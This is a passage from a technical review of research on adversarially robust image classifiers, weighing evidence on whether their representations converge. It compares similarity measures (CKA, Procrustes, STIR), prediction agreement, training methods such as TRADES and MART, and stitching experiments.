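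In a network that isn't smooth, the search for a change to the picture may exploit small irregularities that no other network has. A slightly robust network has fewer of them, so the changes found with it work better on other networks, even though its gradient matches those of standard networks less well. At higher ε, the network gains little more smoothness while its gradient continues to diverge from theirs, so the changes become less effective again.

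If this is right, some of the rise in the cosines may be because a standard network is a poor place to compute the change, rather than because slightly robust networks have more in common with others. Zhang and colleagues studied whether attacks carry over between networks, not whether representations match, and they present their explanation as a conjecture. Their explanation is also compatible with entanglement, since a network that responds to whole patterns may well be smoother than one that depends on a few faint details. Still, it makes the rise weaker evidence of shared features.

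### The conflict over very robust networks

Jones states that robustness makes a network more similar to others "at any level of robustness". Taken literally, this means a network with an ε of 5 should resemble standard networks more than one with an ε of 0.5 does. Springer and colleagues found the opposite for all twelve destinations.

Part of the conflict may come from the wording. The abstract of *If you've trained one you've trained them all* says only that robust networks overlap with standard networks of many architectures, not that the overlap keeps growing. The choice of robustness levels also matters. In Springer and colleagues' results, eight of the twelve destinations scored higher at ε = 3 than at ε = 0, so comparing only those two levels would show a rise in most cases but not the peak between them.

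The limit on changes to the picture might explain some of the rest. Jones and colleagues set no effective limit. With a limit of 16/255, the search may fail to bring a very robust source's representation close to the target, because small changes have little effect on these networks. That could explain low scores in other networks, but Springer and colleagues don't report how close the match was in the source itself. The limit isn't very tight, though. If every colour value moves by the full 16 steps, the change has an ℓ2 size of about 24, nearly five times the largest budget used to train any of the sources.

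*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* provides some evidence that the limit isn't the whole explanation. There the researchers inverted test pictures without such a limit, through networks with different values of ε, and recorded the percentage that other networks labelled correctly:

| Network tested | Ordinary pictures | Inverted, ε = 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
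| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 86.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Nine-class ImageNet, standard | 94.8 | 51.9 | 76.3 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 47.2 |
| Nine-class ImageNet, robust | 82.9 | 44.1 | 46.1 | 49.0 | 51.7 | 56.0 |

The standard networks show a similar rise and fall. But a robust network is less accurate, so pictures inverted through it carry less information about the correct class. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, the robust network with ε = 1/2 was about 8 points less accurate than the standard one. That alone could account for most of the 11-point fall between ε = 1/16 and ε = 1/2. The table therefore makes the limit a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

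The similarity scores differ as well, since CKA gives more weight to the directions of largest variation. Suppose the largest differences in both a very robust network and a standard one are between animals and objects. Pictures inverted through the robust network might preserve that division, and so produce a high CKA, but lack the details that make a standard network represent one particular cat like another. The cosines for individual pairs would then be low. Both findings could be correct, because they would concern different aspects of the representation.

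Springer and colleagues also used only one architecture, ResNet-50, for their ImageNet sources, because they relied on robust networks that others had already trained. ResNet-50 may be unusual, but Jones's statement covers every architecture, so a single clear exception would refute it. Using one architecture is a bigger problem for Springer and colleagues' own recommendation to study a slightly robust network, since one with a different architecture might not overlap with so many standard networks.

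The 2025 re-test doesn't settle the matter because Klabunde and colleagues only compared networks that had the same ε, but their materials would be useful for an experiment that could settle it. They used Salman and colleagues' networks, which come in several architectures at each robustness level, and scored them with CKA and three other measures. A researcher could take sources of several architectures at every level, invert the same pairs of pictures through each with and without the 16/255 limit, and record how closely each source matched its target. The researcher could then show the pictures to standard and robust networks of other architectures and calculate the cosines and the four similarity measures.

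If overlap with standard networks still fell on every measure at high ε without the limit, Jones's statement would be false for standard networks. If the overlap fell only with the limit, and the very robust sources had failed to match their targets, the limit would have caused the fall. If only the cosines fell, that would suggest that very robust networks share the broad arrangement of pictures with standard networks but not the detail.

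### Choosing a network for a purpose

Even without that experiment, there is good reason to think the best network to study depends on which networks one wants to learn about. On the nine-class ImageNet, raising the source's ε from 1/16 to 1 lowered the standard network's accuracy on the inverted pictures from 76% to 47%, but raised the robust network's from 46% to 56%. Springer and colleagues found a similar contrast on the full ImageNet when they altered pictures to produce a chosen wrong label. Changes computed on a standard source didn't work on networks with an ε of 3, but changes computed on more robust sources worked much better.

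A researcher interested in very robust networks should therefore study one of them. For standard convolutional networks, the better choice is a source with an ε of about 0.1 to 0.5, and for transformers one of about 0.5 to 1. Klabunde and colleagues hold a compatible view. They suggest that extremely robust networks might offer a way to study their whole class at once, but might also be too inaccurate to compare with the networks people use, and so not worth the effort.

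Studying a slightly robust network also has drawbacks. Slightly robust networks resemble one another less than very robust ones do, at least on ImageNet, so the findings may depend more on which one the researcher picks. The features are also harder to see, because pictures inverted through a less robust network stay closer to the starting picture.

The overlap may also be small for some networks. ViT's score tripled with a slightly robust source, but only to 0.206. A researcher who found a feature in a slightly robust ResNet-50 would still have to check whether ViT uses it.

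## The case that robust networks converge only in part

Studying one robust network, whether very or slightly robust, can tell researchers about others only if robust networks are alike. Klabunde and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, presented at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They confirmed that on ImageNet, networks' representations become more alike as robustness increases, but found that their predictions do not. On two other datasets, part of the trend in representations disappeared.

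The evidence from 2022 drew three complaints. Jones and colleagues had concentrated on representations, although users see a classifier's labels. Much of the evidence came from linear CKA, which has known faults. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet, so it was unclear whether robustness alone was enough for convergence or whether training on that dataset was also necessary.

### Three datasets and four measures

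The re-test covers seven convolutional architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, two wider versions of ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. For the full ImageNet (ImageNet1k), Klabunde and colleagues used the networks that Salman and colleagues had released and trained the missing ones with the same settings. They also trained four of the architectures on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, and all seven on CIFAR-10.

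The ImageNet networks had an ε of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 3 in the ℓ2 norm. The largest ε on CIFAR-10 was 1, which is about as strict as 7 on ImageNet because CIFAR-10 images are smaller.

Each comparison involves two networks with the same ε and the same training data. Seven networks make 21 pairs, which give 42 comparisons on inverted images because either network in a pair can produce the images. The ImageNet100 comparisons use only four networks, which make 6 pairs, so they provide much less evidence.

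Klabunde and colleagues used four measures of similarity between representations. Linear CKA compares the overall arrangement of the pictures. Orthogonal Procrustes does too, but it rotates and reflects one network's table of activations until it fits the other's as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains:

$$d = \min_{Q}\|RQ - R'\|_F$$

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. Both tables are centred and have a total size of 1, so d is at most √2. The researchers convert d to a score of (2 − d)/2, which runs from about 0.29 for unrelated tables to 1 for a perfect fit.

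The Jaccard measure is more local. It finds each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network, then divides the number of pictures on both lists by the number on at least one. If five of the ten match, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. Representation topology divergence links pictures whose representations lie within a given distance of each other and tracks how clusters and loops form as that distance grows. It then adds up the differences between the two networks. The total has no fixed scale, so only its trend is informative.

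All four measures ignore rotation, reflection, overall scale and a shift of the whole arrangement, so two representations that differ only in those ways should get the maximum score on each. The measures should differ mainly in how much other differences lower the score.

The researchers compared the networks' predictions using agreement and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The divergence compares the probabilities that two networks give to every class, so it can detect a difference in confidence even if both networks choose the same label. It is calculated for each picture by averaging the two lists of probabilities and measuring how far each list is from the average.

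### Predictions on ordinary and inverted pictures

Klabunde and colleagues report two results that don't look like robust networks converging on a single solution. On ordinary pictures, the networks' average agreement on labels fell as ε rose, whereas interchangeable networks would give almost every picture the same label. The Jensen–Shannon scores also became more spread out, so the pairs of networks differed more in how closely their probabilities matched.

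On inverted images, both measures instead rose with robustness on ImageNet1k and CIFAR-10, but they stayed too low for the networks to count as equivalent.

These two trends can be reconciled. Suppose inversion alters a picture of a toucan until network A represents it the same way as a particular photograph of a cat. A then gives the altered picture almost the same scores as the cat photograph. If A and a second network, B, are standard networks, the picture still looks like a toucan with a faint pattern added, and B may not respond to that pattern. If they are robust, the picture contains visible parts of a cat, so B is much more likely to label it a cat.

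But if A and B disagree about the original photograph, with A calling the cat a lynx and B calling it a tabby, they will probably disagree about the inverted image too. As robustness increases, agreement on inverted images should therefore start low and rise towards the level of agreement on ordinary pictures, even if that level is itself falling. On this reading, more robust networks respond to more of the same features but still turn them into different labels.

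### How much of the fall comes from lower accuracy

A simpler explanation for the falling agreement is that robust networks make more mistakes. With 1,000 classes, there are 999 ways to mislabel a picture, so two networks that are wrong more often will usually disagree more often, however similar their representations are.

Klabunde and colleagues respond with limits on how much two networks of known accuracy can disagree. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, give these limits in terms of the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the share d of inputs that the networks label differently:

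$$|e_1-e_2| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(1,\, e_1+e_2)$$

Two networks with accuracies of 60% and 58% can agree on as many as 98% of the pictures or as few as 18%. They must disagree on at least 2%, because the first is right on 2% more of the pictures. If they never mislabel the same picture, they disagree on 40% + 42% = 82%.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) works out two cases between these extremes. In the first, the networks' answers are independent. Both networks are then right on 34.8% of pictures (0.60 × 0.58), and they hardly ever give the same wrong label out of 999, so agreement is about 35%. In the second, the weaker network's answers match the stronger one's except for a few labels changed at random, and agreement is about 97%.

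Applying the same formulas to the accuracies of the seven ImageNet1k networks gives these averages over the 21 pairs, in per cent:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 75.6 | 63.0 |
| Highest possible agreement | 96.8 | 93.0 |
| Agreement if answers were independent | 57.1 | 39.7 |
| Lowest possible agreement | 51.1 | 26.1 |

The agreement that Klabunde and colleagues observed was well below the upper limit, so lower accuracy didn't force the networks to disagree as much as they did. The highest possible agreement drops by only about 4 points, while the agreement between independent networks drops by 17. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because lower accuracy could still easily make lower agreement likely.

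Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, give a rough idea of how large a fall to expect. They trained the same architecture twice, changing only the random seed, and found that the two networks gave different predictions about as often as each was wrong. This held on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers.

If the networks are well calibrated as a group, two training runs provably agree with each other, on average, as often as one run is right. For example, suppose 70% of training runs label each picture in a set "cat" and 30% label it "dog". Calibration means that 70% of these pictures are cats and 30% are dogs. Two runs chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. One run chosen at random is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.58.

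If this rule applied to the seven ImageNet networks, the drop in accuracy from ε = 0 to ε = 3 would by itself lower agreement by about 12.5 points. Jiang and colleagues found that the error rate could be up to 1.3 times the disagreement when two runs used the same training data. At that ratio, the expected fall would be nearer 10 points.

The rule may not transfer well to the re-test, though, because it concerns repeated runs of one architecture and the re-test compared different ones. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which makes the rule less reliable for networks that make many mistakes. The rule also failed for Klabunde and Lemmerich's own networks, which classify the nodes of a graph. On one dataset, networks with 69% accuracy disagreed on only 7 to 10% of nodes, while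 the rule would predict 31%.

Even so, Klabunde and Lemmerich found that disagreement and error were highly correlated. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), which covers predictions about patients, describes the same link in individual cases, with networks agreeing most on those they usually get right. The direction of the effect on robust networks is clear, but its exact size is uncertain.

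The appendix to the re-test also contains a result that favours convergence. Agreement rose with robustness when measured by its position between the lowest and highest possible values. In a made-up example, average agreement falls from 80% at ε = 0 to 70% at ε = 3, but its position in the range rises from 63% to 66%. Klabunde and colleagues give this result little weight because the lowest possible agreement is unrealistic. It requires the networks' correct answers to overlap as little as possible and their wrong answers never to match. Measuring from the agreement expected if the networks answered independently avoids that problem, and the positions in the made-up example are then almost equal, at 58% and 57%.

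So the fall in agreement is good evidence that robust networks aren't interchangeable as classifiers, since one network's label for a picture is a less reliable guide to another's than it is among standard networks. The fall is weak evidence that robustness makes networks differ more than their accuracy would suggest. A better baseline would be the agreement between two networks of the same architecture, trained at the same ε from different random starts. If networks of different architectures agreed about as often, the choice of architecture would add little disagreement.

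### Representations on the three datasets

On ImageNet1k, all four similarity measures rose with robustness, for both ordinary and inverted pictures. This largely answers the complaint about CKA, because the convergence that Jones and colleagues found doesn't depend on one faulty score. However, some of the other measures gave lower absolute similarity than CKA.

On ordinary images from ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, by contrast, Klabunde and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and similarity as measured by CKA, Procrustes or topology divergence, although the Jaccard scores did correlate significantly. In absolute terms, similarity was high on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10. Mechanistic similarity, measured on inverted images, rose with robustness on all three datasets.

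Mechanistic similarity is the more important of the two for the modified universality hypothesis. The co-occurring features that Jones described may already inflate the scores of standard networks on ordinary pictures. Two networks that score 0.80 while sharing no features can gain at most 0.20, even if robust training makes their features identical. This could explain the missing trend on ImageNet100, where similarity was high.

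That explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where similarity had plenty of room to rise. A better one may be that many of the CIFAR-10 networks hadn't learned the task well. The widest standard network, with 221 million parameters, reached only 82.5% accuracy, while ResNet-18 reached 93.2% with 11 million. At ε = 1, accuracies ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. ResNet-18's accuracy also rose from 81.9% at ε = 0.25 to 90.3% at ε = 0.5, although accuracy normally falls as robustness increases. With accuracy this uneven, the missing trend might be due to the networks' training rather than to the dataset.

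The ImageNet100 networks were reasonably accurate, at 66 to 76% for ε = 3, but six pairs at each level are too few to detect a modest trend. The two datasets therefore leave it in doubt whether the 2022 result generalises, but they do not show that it is limited to ImageNet1k.

Some ImageNet1k networks are odd as well. DenseNet-161 with an ε of 1 was labelled robust, but it classified only 13.3% of pictures correctly under attack, compared with 62.7% for the version with an ε of 3. Such networks make the trend less clear at intermediate values of ε, but they don't affect the difference between ε = 0 and ε = 3.

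The mechanistic results may also depend on whether the search for inverted images ran long enough. Klabunde and colleagues write that they modified each seed picture in three steps, whereas Jones's code takes 2,000. A search that stopped too early would leave a robust network's images close to the seeds, because small changes barely affect its representation. Similarity would then rise with robustness simply because the images were little more than ordinary pictures. The examples in the paper are reassuring, since the images from robust networks plainly contain parts of the target. It would still help to know how closely the typical inverted image matched its target.

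### Pictures that two networks label differently

Representations on ImageNet1k become more alike, yet the networks' predictions still differ. One explanation may be that two networks represent most pictures in nearly the same way but represent those on which their predictions differ quite differently, which an average over all pictures would hide. To check, Klabunde and colleagues took the networks with an ε of 3 and calculated each pair's similarity separately for the pictures on which their predictions matched and those on which they differed.

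Klabunde and colleagues found the reverse of what this explanation predicts. According to CKA, Procrustes and topology divergence, the networks' representations were more similar for pictures they disagreed about. The Jaccard score was lower for those pictures, but typically by less than one neighbour out of ten. They call the result unintuitive and leave it as an open problem.

The number of pictures may partly explain the CKA result. Two unrelated tables of random numbers, each with N rows (pictures) and D columns (neurons), have a linear CKA of about D/(N + D), so a smaller group of pictures gets a higher score by chance. If the networks disagreed as often as they erred, 10,000 pictures would divide into 6,300 on which they agreed and 3,700 on which they disagreed. With 2,048 neurons, the chance scores for these groups would be about 0.25 and 0.36. Real activations aren't random, so the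 effect on them should be smaller, but a slightly higher score for the pictures on which the networks disagreed might still disappear if the two groups were the same size.

In either case, the groups differ too little to explain why the networks disagree so often. The only remaining candidate is the final layer.

### Retraining the classifiers

In their survey of similarity measures, Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classifier accounts for the whole difference. The final classifier is a single linear layer, which in ResNet-50 has about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million parameters.

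The re-test suggests that these layers might fail to converge because they have too little time to become similar during training. Earlier work by Raghu and colleagues found that networks settle roughly from the input end to the output end, so the classifiers of two robust networks would receive similar representations only late in training.

To test this, Klabunde and colleagues removed the classifier from each of the ImageNet1k networks with an ε of 3. They replaced it with a linear layer with random weights, known as a probe, and trained the probe for 30 passes through the standard ImageNet1k training set.

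The probes were less accurate than the original classifiers on ordinary pictures, and the networks lost some of their robustness. But the probes agreed with one another more than the original classifiers did, and even more than standard networks do. The exception was a cluster of pairs that included a ResNet-18 probe, which performed poorly. ResNet-18 was already the least accurate of the seven robust networks, at 53.1%.

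Lower accuracy usually goes with lower agreement, so it can't explain this rise. The result also supports convergence without relying on a similarity score. Training a linear classifier on a fixed representation is a convex problem, so different random starts can't get stuck in separate local minima. If one network's representation were a rotated copy of another's, the best classifier for each would give the same labels. We would therefore expect high agreement between probes if the representations of robust networks are close to rotated copies of each other.

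However, Klabunde and colleagues didn't report an important control, the agreement between probes trained on standard networks. All the probes had the same training procedure, which might raise agreement on any reasonable representation. Without the control, it isn't clear how much of the increase depends on robustness.

The experiment also changed two things at once. During adversarial training, each original classifier learned from pictures altered to fool its own network, so no two classifiers were trained on quite the same data, while the probes all learned from the same standard pictures. The original classifiers may therefore have differed because of the attacks and not because their representations settled late. Training new probes on attacked pictures would help separate the two explanations. Whatever made the original classifiers differ, the result shows that robust representations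 can support more consistent predictions than those classifiers give.

How much this damages the hypothesis depends on how one states the hypothesis. The abstract of *If you've trained one you've trained them all* says that robust networks "tend toward a universal set of representations". Falling agreement doesn't contradict that claim, because the final classifier isn't part of the representation, but it does contradict the paper's title if one takes the title to mean that trained networks are interchangeable. Klabunde and colleagues read the hypothesis in this broader way and conclude that it needs another modification, because it doesn't apply to every component of a robust network.

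Researchers who compare ordinary networks face a similar ambiguity. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures, partly by checking whether pairs of networks with less similar representations also made more different predictions. They note that such a test can't show whether a difference in predictions comes from the representations or from the classifiers.

### What partial convergence offers interpretability

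Klabunde and colleagues think that robust networks are still partly suited to interpretability research. They think findings about how one robust network turns image features into a representation could carry over to others, since mechanistic similarity rose on every dataset. Findings about how it turns the representation into a label are less likely to carry over, unless researchers first retrain the classifiers.

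They expect networks in general to have both universal and non-universal parts. The universal parts would interest anyone who studies neural networks, but the others might be worth studying only in the most advanced models or in models that matter for some particular reason. It is difficult to tell which parts are universal, and they advise against relying on similarity scores to do so. They regard the scores as a tool for exploration and think researchers should confirm the results with other experiments.

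CKA on ImageNet1k was still rising at ε = 3, so making networks more robust might raise it further. But that would also widen the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks, which makes Klabunde and colleagues doubt whether extremely robust networks are worth studying in detail. The gap is already large at ε = 3, where the most accurate of their seven ImageNet1k networks labels 69.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 69.8% for the least accurate standard network.

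## Whether the match holds for other training methods, hostile inputs and inner layers

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from networks made robust with the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers mainly compared these networks at the penultimate layer, on images that were not chosen to tell them apart. But a robust network may be trained with another method and may face inputs chosen by an attacker, and most of its processing happens before the penultimate layer. Smaller experiments, mainly on CIFAR-10, have changed one or two of these conditions at a time.

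### Measuring what two networks both ignore

A network is invariant to a change in a picture if the change leaves the network's representation of the picture the same. A network that responds only to cat ears, for instance, is invariant to any change in the tail. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues introduced a score for shared invariance, STIR ("similarity through inverted representations"), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*.

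The score needs a reference network, m₁, and a target network, m₂. For each picture in a batch X, the researcher makes an inverted image through m₁, starting from random noise. The inverted images form a second batch, X′. The researcher then shows both batches to m₂ and compares its two tables of activations, averaging over k pairs of batches:

$$\text{STIR}(m_2\,|\,m_1) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{X'} \text{CKA}\big(m_2(X),\, m_2(X')\big)$$

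Jones and colleagues calculated CKA between two networks on inverted images. STIR instead compares the target network's activations on the original images with its activations on the inverted ones, so the score can be high even if the two networks arrange the images differently. STIR also depends on the order of the networks. Suppose m₁ has one neuron for ears and one for tails, m₂ has only a neuron for tails, and ears and tails vary independently and by equal amounts. Inverting through m₁ reproduces both features, so the activations of m₂ don't change and STIR is 1. If the roles are swapped, the inverted images have the right tails but no ears, so the ear neuron doesn't activate and STIR falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

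Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starts and in whether the training was adversarial. The robust ones had an ℓ2 budget of 1. These are the results at the penultimate layer, with two values where either network in a pair can be the reference:

| Reference | Target | CKA, ordinary pictures | STIR | Same label on inverted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
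| Standard | Standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 52.1%, 34.7% |
| Robust | Robust | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.509 | 55.5% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.405 | 14.0% |

On ordinary pictures, CKA is slightly higher for the two standard networks than for the two robust ones, but STIR is much higher for the robust ones. The two standard networks arrange photographs almost identically, but each responds to many changes that the other ignores. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where they started inversion from a picture of another class. Here the dataset is different and inversion starts from noise.

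Convergence is easiest between two networks with the same architecture. Nanda and colleagues also compared ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-16 and VGG-19, and found that robust networks shared many invariances even across these architectures, consistent with the nine-architecture result on ImageNet. When they compared a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, adversarial training substantially raised shared invariance at every layer, even though the two networks had learned from different images and classes. This is encouraging because Klabunde and colleagues found that the trend in ordinary similarity depended on the dataset.

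### Other ways to make a network robust

Mądry's method trains a network to give attacked pictures their correct labels. TRADES, a later method, separates accuracy from stability:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),\,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct labels on ordinary pictures. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, even if the original output was wrong, and β sets the weight of this penalty. A third method, MART, resembles Mądry's but gives extra weight to pictures the network gets wrong.

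Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of the three methods. The networks had similar accuracy, with and without an attack, but their shared invariance across the layers was only about 0.5. It was far higher between two networks trained by Mądry's method from different random starts, so the researchers concluded that the methods achieve robustness in very different ways.

The evidence for this is weaker than the figure of 0.5 suggests. The graph's caption makes an exception for the pair trained with Mądry's method and TRADES, which leaves MART as the clearest outlier. Scores were much higher on VGG-16, though still lower for Mądry's method paired with MART, so the effect of the training method seems to depend on the architecture.

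The value of β used for TRADES is also uncertain, because the main text gives it as 0.1 and the appendix as 1. Both are low compared with the 10 that Balogh and Jelasity (2023) chose for maximum robustness in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*. At 0.1, TRADES would come close to ordinary training.

Comparing two MART networks with different random starts would help to interpret the result. If they also scored only 0.5 with each other, MART would produce less convergence, and the low score between methods wouldn't mean that each method leads to its own set of features. Either way, a researcher couldn't assume that a network trained with Mądry's method represents every robust network.

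Other work suggests that the choice of training method matters less. Cianfarani and colleagues (2022), whose findings Balogh and Jelasity discuss, used CKA to compare many layers of robust networks and found that Mądry's method and TRADES produced very similar representations in a Wide ResNet. This agrees with the exception in the caption. But CKA on ordinary or attacked images can miss differences in invariance, as it did for the two standard ResNet-18s.

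The same researchers varied the attacks used in training. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks were about as similar, layer by layer, as two networks trained against the same attack. Networks trained against simulated snow or striped "Gabor" noise were less similar to the ℓ∞ network than one trained against JPEG distortions was. When the attacks could change images more, the match also weakened in deeper layers, even between networks trained against attacks that look alike. Robust networks may therefore converge across the usual norms but not across every kind of robustness.

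#### Learning with and without labels

All these methods use class labels. Contrastive learning instead trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of one picture, such as two crops, and different representations to different pictures. Supervised contrastive learning also uses labels to give pictures of the same class similar representations. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compared both contrastive methods with ordinary supervised learning, using ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

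After standard training, the three learning methods produced very different representations of attacked images, except in the lowest layers. After adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, CKA between the methods' representations rose noticeably. Ghofrani and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial training leads to a universal set of representations regardless of the learning method.

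Using attacked images makes the conclusion less secure. An attack severely distorts a standard network's representation, so two standard networks could score low on attacked images even if they share many features. Adversarial training largely prevents this distortion, so CKA could rise for that reason alone. Inverted images would be a better test because they would show whether the networks respond to the same features.

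The networks also differed greatly in robustness. On CIFAR-10, under an attack of 8/255 on the whole network, the supervised network labelled 32.5% of pictures correctly. The contrastive network labelled only 11.9% correctly when its final classifier was trained on ordinary pictures. It did much better against attacks aimed at its representation, with 65.9% accuracy. So a network can have a representation that is robust in one sense and still be easy to fool as a classifier.

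### Pictures chosen to separate two networks

The scores so far describe typical inverted images. For any picture, though, a huge number of images give the reference network nearly the same representation, and a hostile search can look for one that the target network represents very differently. Nanda and colleagues did this by minimising

$$\|m_1(x')-m_1(x)\|_2 - \|m_2(x')-m_2(x)\|_2$$

The first term keeps the reference network's representation still, and the second rewards movement in the target's. They calculated STIR on the resulting images, and also recorded how far such a search moved the pictures in ℓ2 distance:

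| Held still | Moved | Worst-case STIR | Average change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 0.085, 0.064 | 8.6, 8.6 |
| Robust | Robust | 0.096, 0.078 | 17.1, 16.2 |
| Robust | Standard | 0.070 | 7.4 |
| Standard | Robust | 0.054 | 19.3 |

Pairs of robust networks scored about 94% of the maximum on typical inverted images but less than 10% on these, hardly more than standard networks. Taken at face value, this means that any two robust networks have very different blind spots.

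But the test is too severe to show how much two networks have in common. It doesn't limit how much a picture can be changed, and the changes that separated two robust networks had a size of about 16 or 17, compared with a limit of 1 in training. A change of size 17, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts every colour value by about 78 on a scale of 0 to 255.

When such large changes are allowed, a search can find one that affects two almost identical networks very differently. Suppose two networks have one neuron each, and each neuron measures how far a picture lies along its own direction, with the two directions 5 degrees apart. If pictures vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the neurons is 0.996. A change of length 17 at right angles to the first neuron's direction has no effect on that neuron but can shift the second by 17 × sin 5°, or about 1.5, which is large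 if the neuron's value typically varies by about 1 between pictures. A change of length 1 in the same direction would shift it by only 0.09.

Nanda and colleagues considered the worst-case score too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks. They put more weight on the size of the change, arguing that networks that share more invariances should be harder to separate. Their figures don't support this well. It took a change of 16 to 19 to move the second network's representation when that network was robust, whether the first was robust or standard, and 7 to 9 when it was standard. The largest change, 19.3, was for the combination with the lowest STIR on typical inverted images. The size of the change seems to reflect how hard the second network is to move, and is weak evidence of whether the two networks have the same invariances.

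Adversarial examples made with a limited budget are a more informative test. Cianfarani and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples for one robust Wide ResNet and tested them on robust networks of other widths. The accuracy of these networks fell from 82–88% on unaltered pictures to 63–71%, compared with 38–43% on adversarial examples made for the networks themselves. On average, the transferred examples reduced accuracy by about two-fifths as much as the networks' own, so robust networks share some of their weaknesses but far from all.

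The same experiment can't easily show whether standard networks have more in common than robust ones do. Adversarial examples made for one standard network reduced the others' accuracy to between 2% and 15%, but standard networks fail under much smaller changes, so even a poorly aimed attack of this size might fool them. A fair comparison would use attacks only slightly stronger than needed to fool each kind of network.

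Whether worst-case differences matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. An average over typical pictures is a sensible test for learning which parts of a fish robust networks usually rely on. It is not enough to guarantee that a second network will behave safely under attack, because the weakness that matters could be in only one of the networks.

### The lopsided match between robust and standard networks

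STIR also directly measures the asymmetric overlap that Jones and colleagues reported. The score was 0.51 when the reference was robust and the target standard, and 0.41 in the opposite direction. (The paper's prose swaps the two scores in one passage, but its tables agree.) The two directions differed much more in how often the networks gave the same label. The standard network matched the robust one on 55.5% of images inverted through the robust network, but the robust network matched the standard one on only 14% of images inverted through the standard network. Guessing would give about 10%.

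Nanda and colleagues propose that robust networks have a "superior" set of invariances and lack the bad ones that standard networks learn. They tested this by adding a moderately robust network, trained with one attack step per picture instead of ten. Under attack it was 34.6% accurate, compared with 51.5% for the stronger network and 0% for the standard one. For all three pairs, STIR was higher when the more robust network was the reference. Between the two robust networks, it was 0.93 with the stronger one as the reference and 0.86 with the weaker one.

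This pattern shows that a robust network's features are not simply a subset of a standard network's. If they were, the robust network should score high as the target, just as the network with fewer features scored 1 in the example with ears and tails. But the robust network scored 0.41, and the less robust one scored 0.34. A better explanation is that inversion through a standard network mostly adds details that a robust network ignores, as in the earlier example of the faint fur pattern.

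*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) found a similar divide with a different method, in networks used as models of the brain. It identified the input changes that most strongly affect each model's response. These changes overlapped more among robust models than among standard ones, and only modestly between robust and standard models. The standard models were sensitive to largely separate sets of changes, even though they predicted brain responses about equally well.

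### Joining the layers of two networks

A network could reach a familiar representation at its penultimate layer by an unfamiliar route. To compare earlier layers, researchers can cut two networks at the same depth and join the front of one to the back of the other, a technique called stitching. If f is the front network, g the end network and i the layer where they meet, the stitched network is

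$$h = g_{>i} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}$$

T is a simple map that converts the activations of f into a form that g can use. In a convolutional network, it applies the same weighted mixture of channels at every position in the image and adds a constant to each channel. The researcher trains only T, which has about 263,000 parameters at the last block of ResNet-18, where there are 512 channels. The whole network has 11 million. If h performs as well as f and g, the representations of f and g at that layer are compatible for the task.

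Balogh and Jelasity stitched ResNet-18 networks at each of eight blocks, using CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Different research groups had trained their two main robust networks, using different methods. One network was 84.6% accurate on ordinary images and 56.7% accurate under attack, and the other was 80.2% and 52.1% accurate.

When the researchers trained the join on ordinary pictures, every combination of robust and standard networks kept its accuracy at every depth. But joining the two robust networks in the first half destroyed their robustness. As a control, the researchers cut a robust network and joined it back to itself. Its robustness also disappeared, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures rose. A representation can't be incompatible with itself, so the loss of robustness must come from how they trained the join rather than from incompatible early layers.

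They therefore trained the join adversarially:

$$\min_T\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L(h(x),y) + \alpha \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

α is the weight given to attacked pictures. With α at 0.5 or 1, the two robust networks could be joined at any depth without losing accuracy or robustness. The networks were trained with different methods, so this is some evidence against the idea that each method produces its own incompatible representation.

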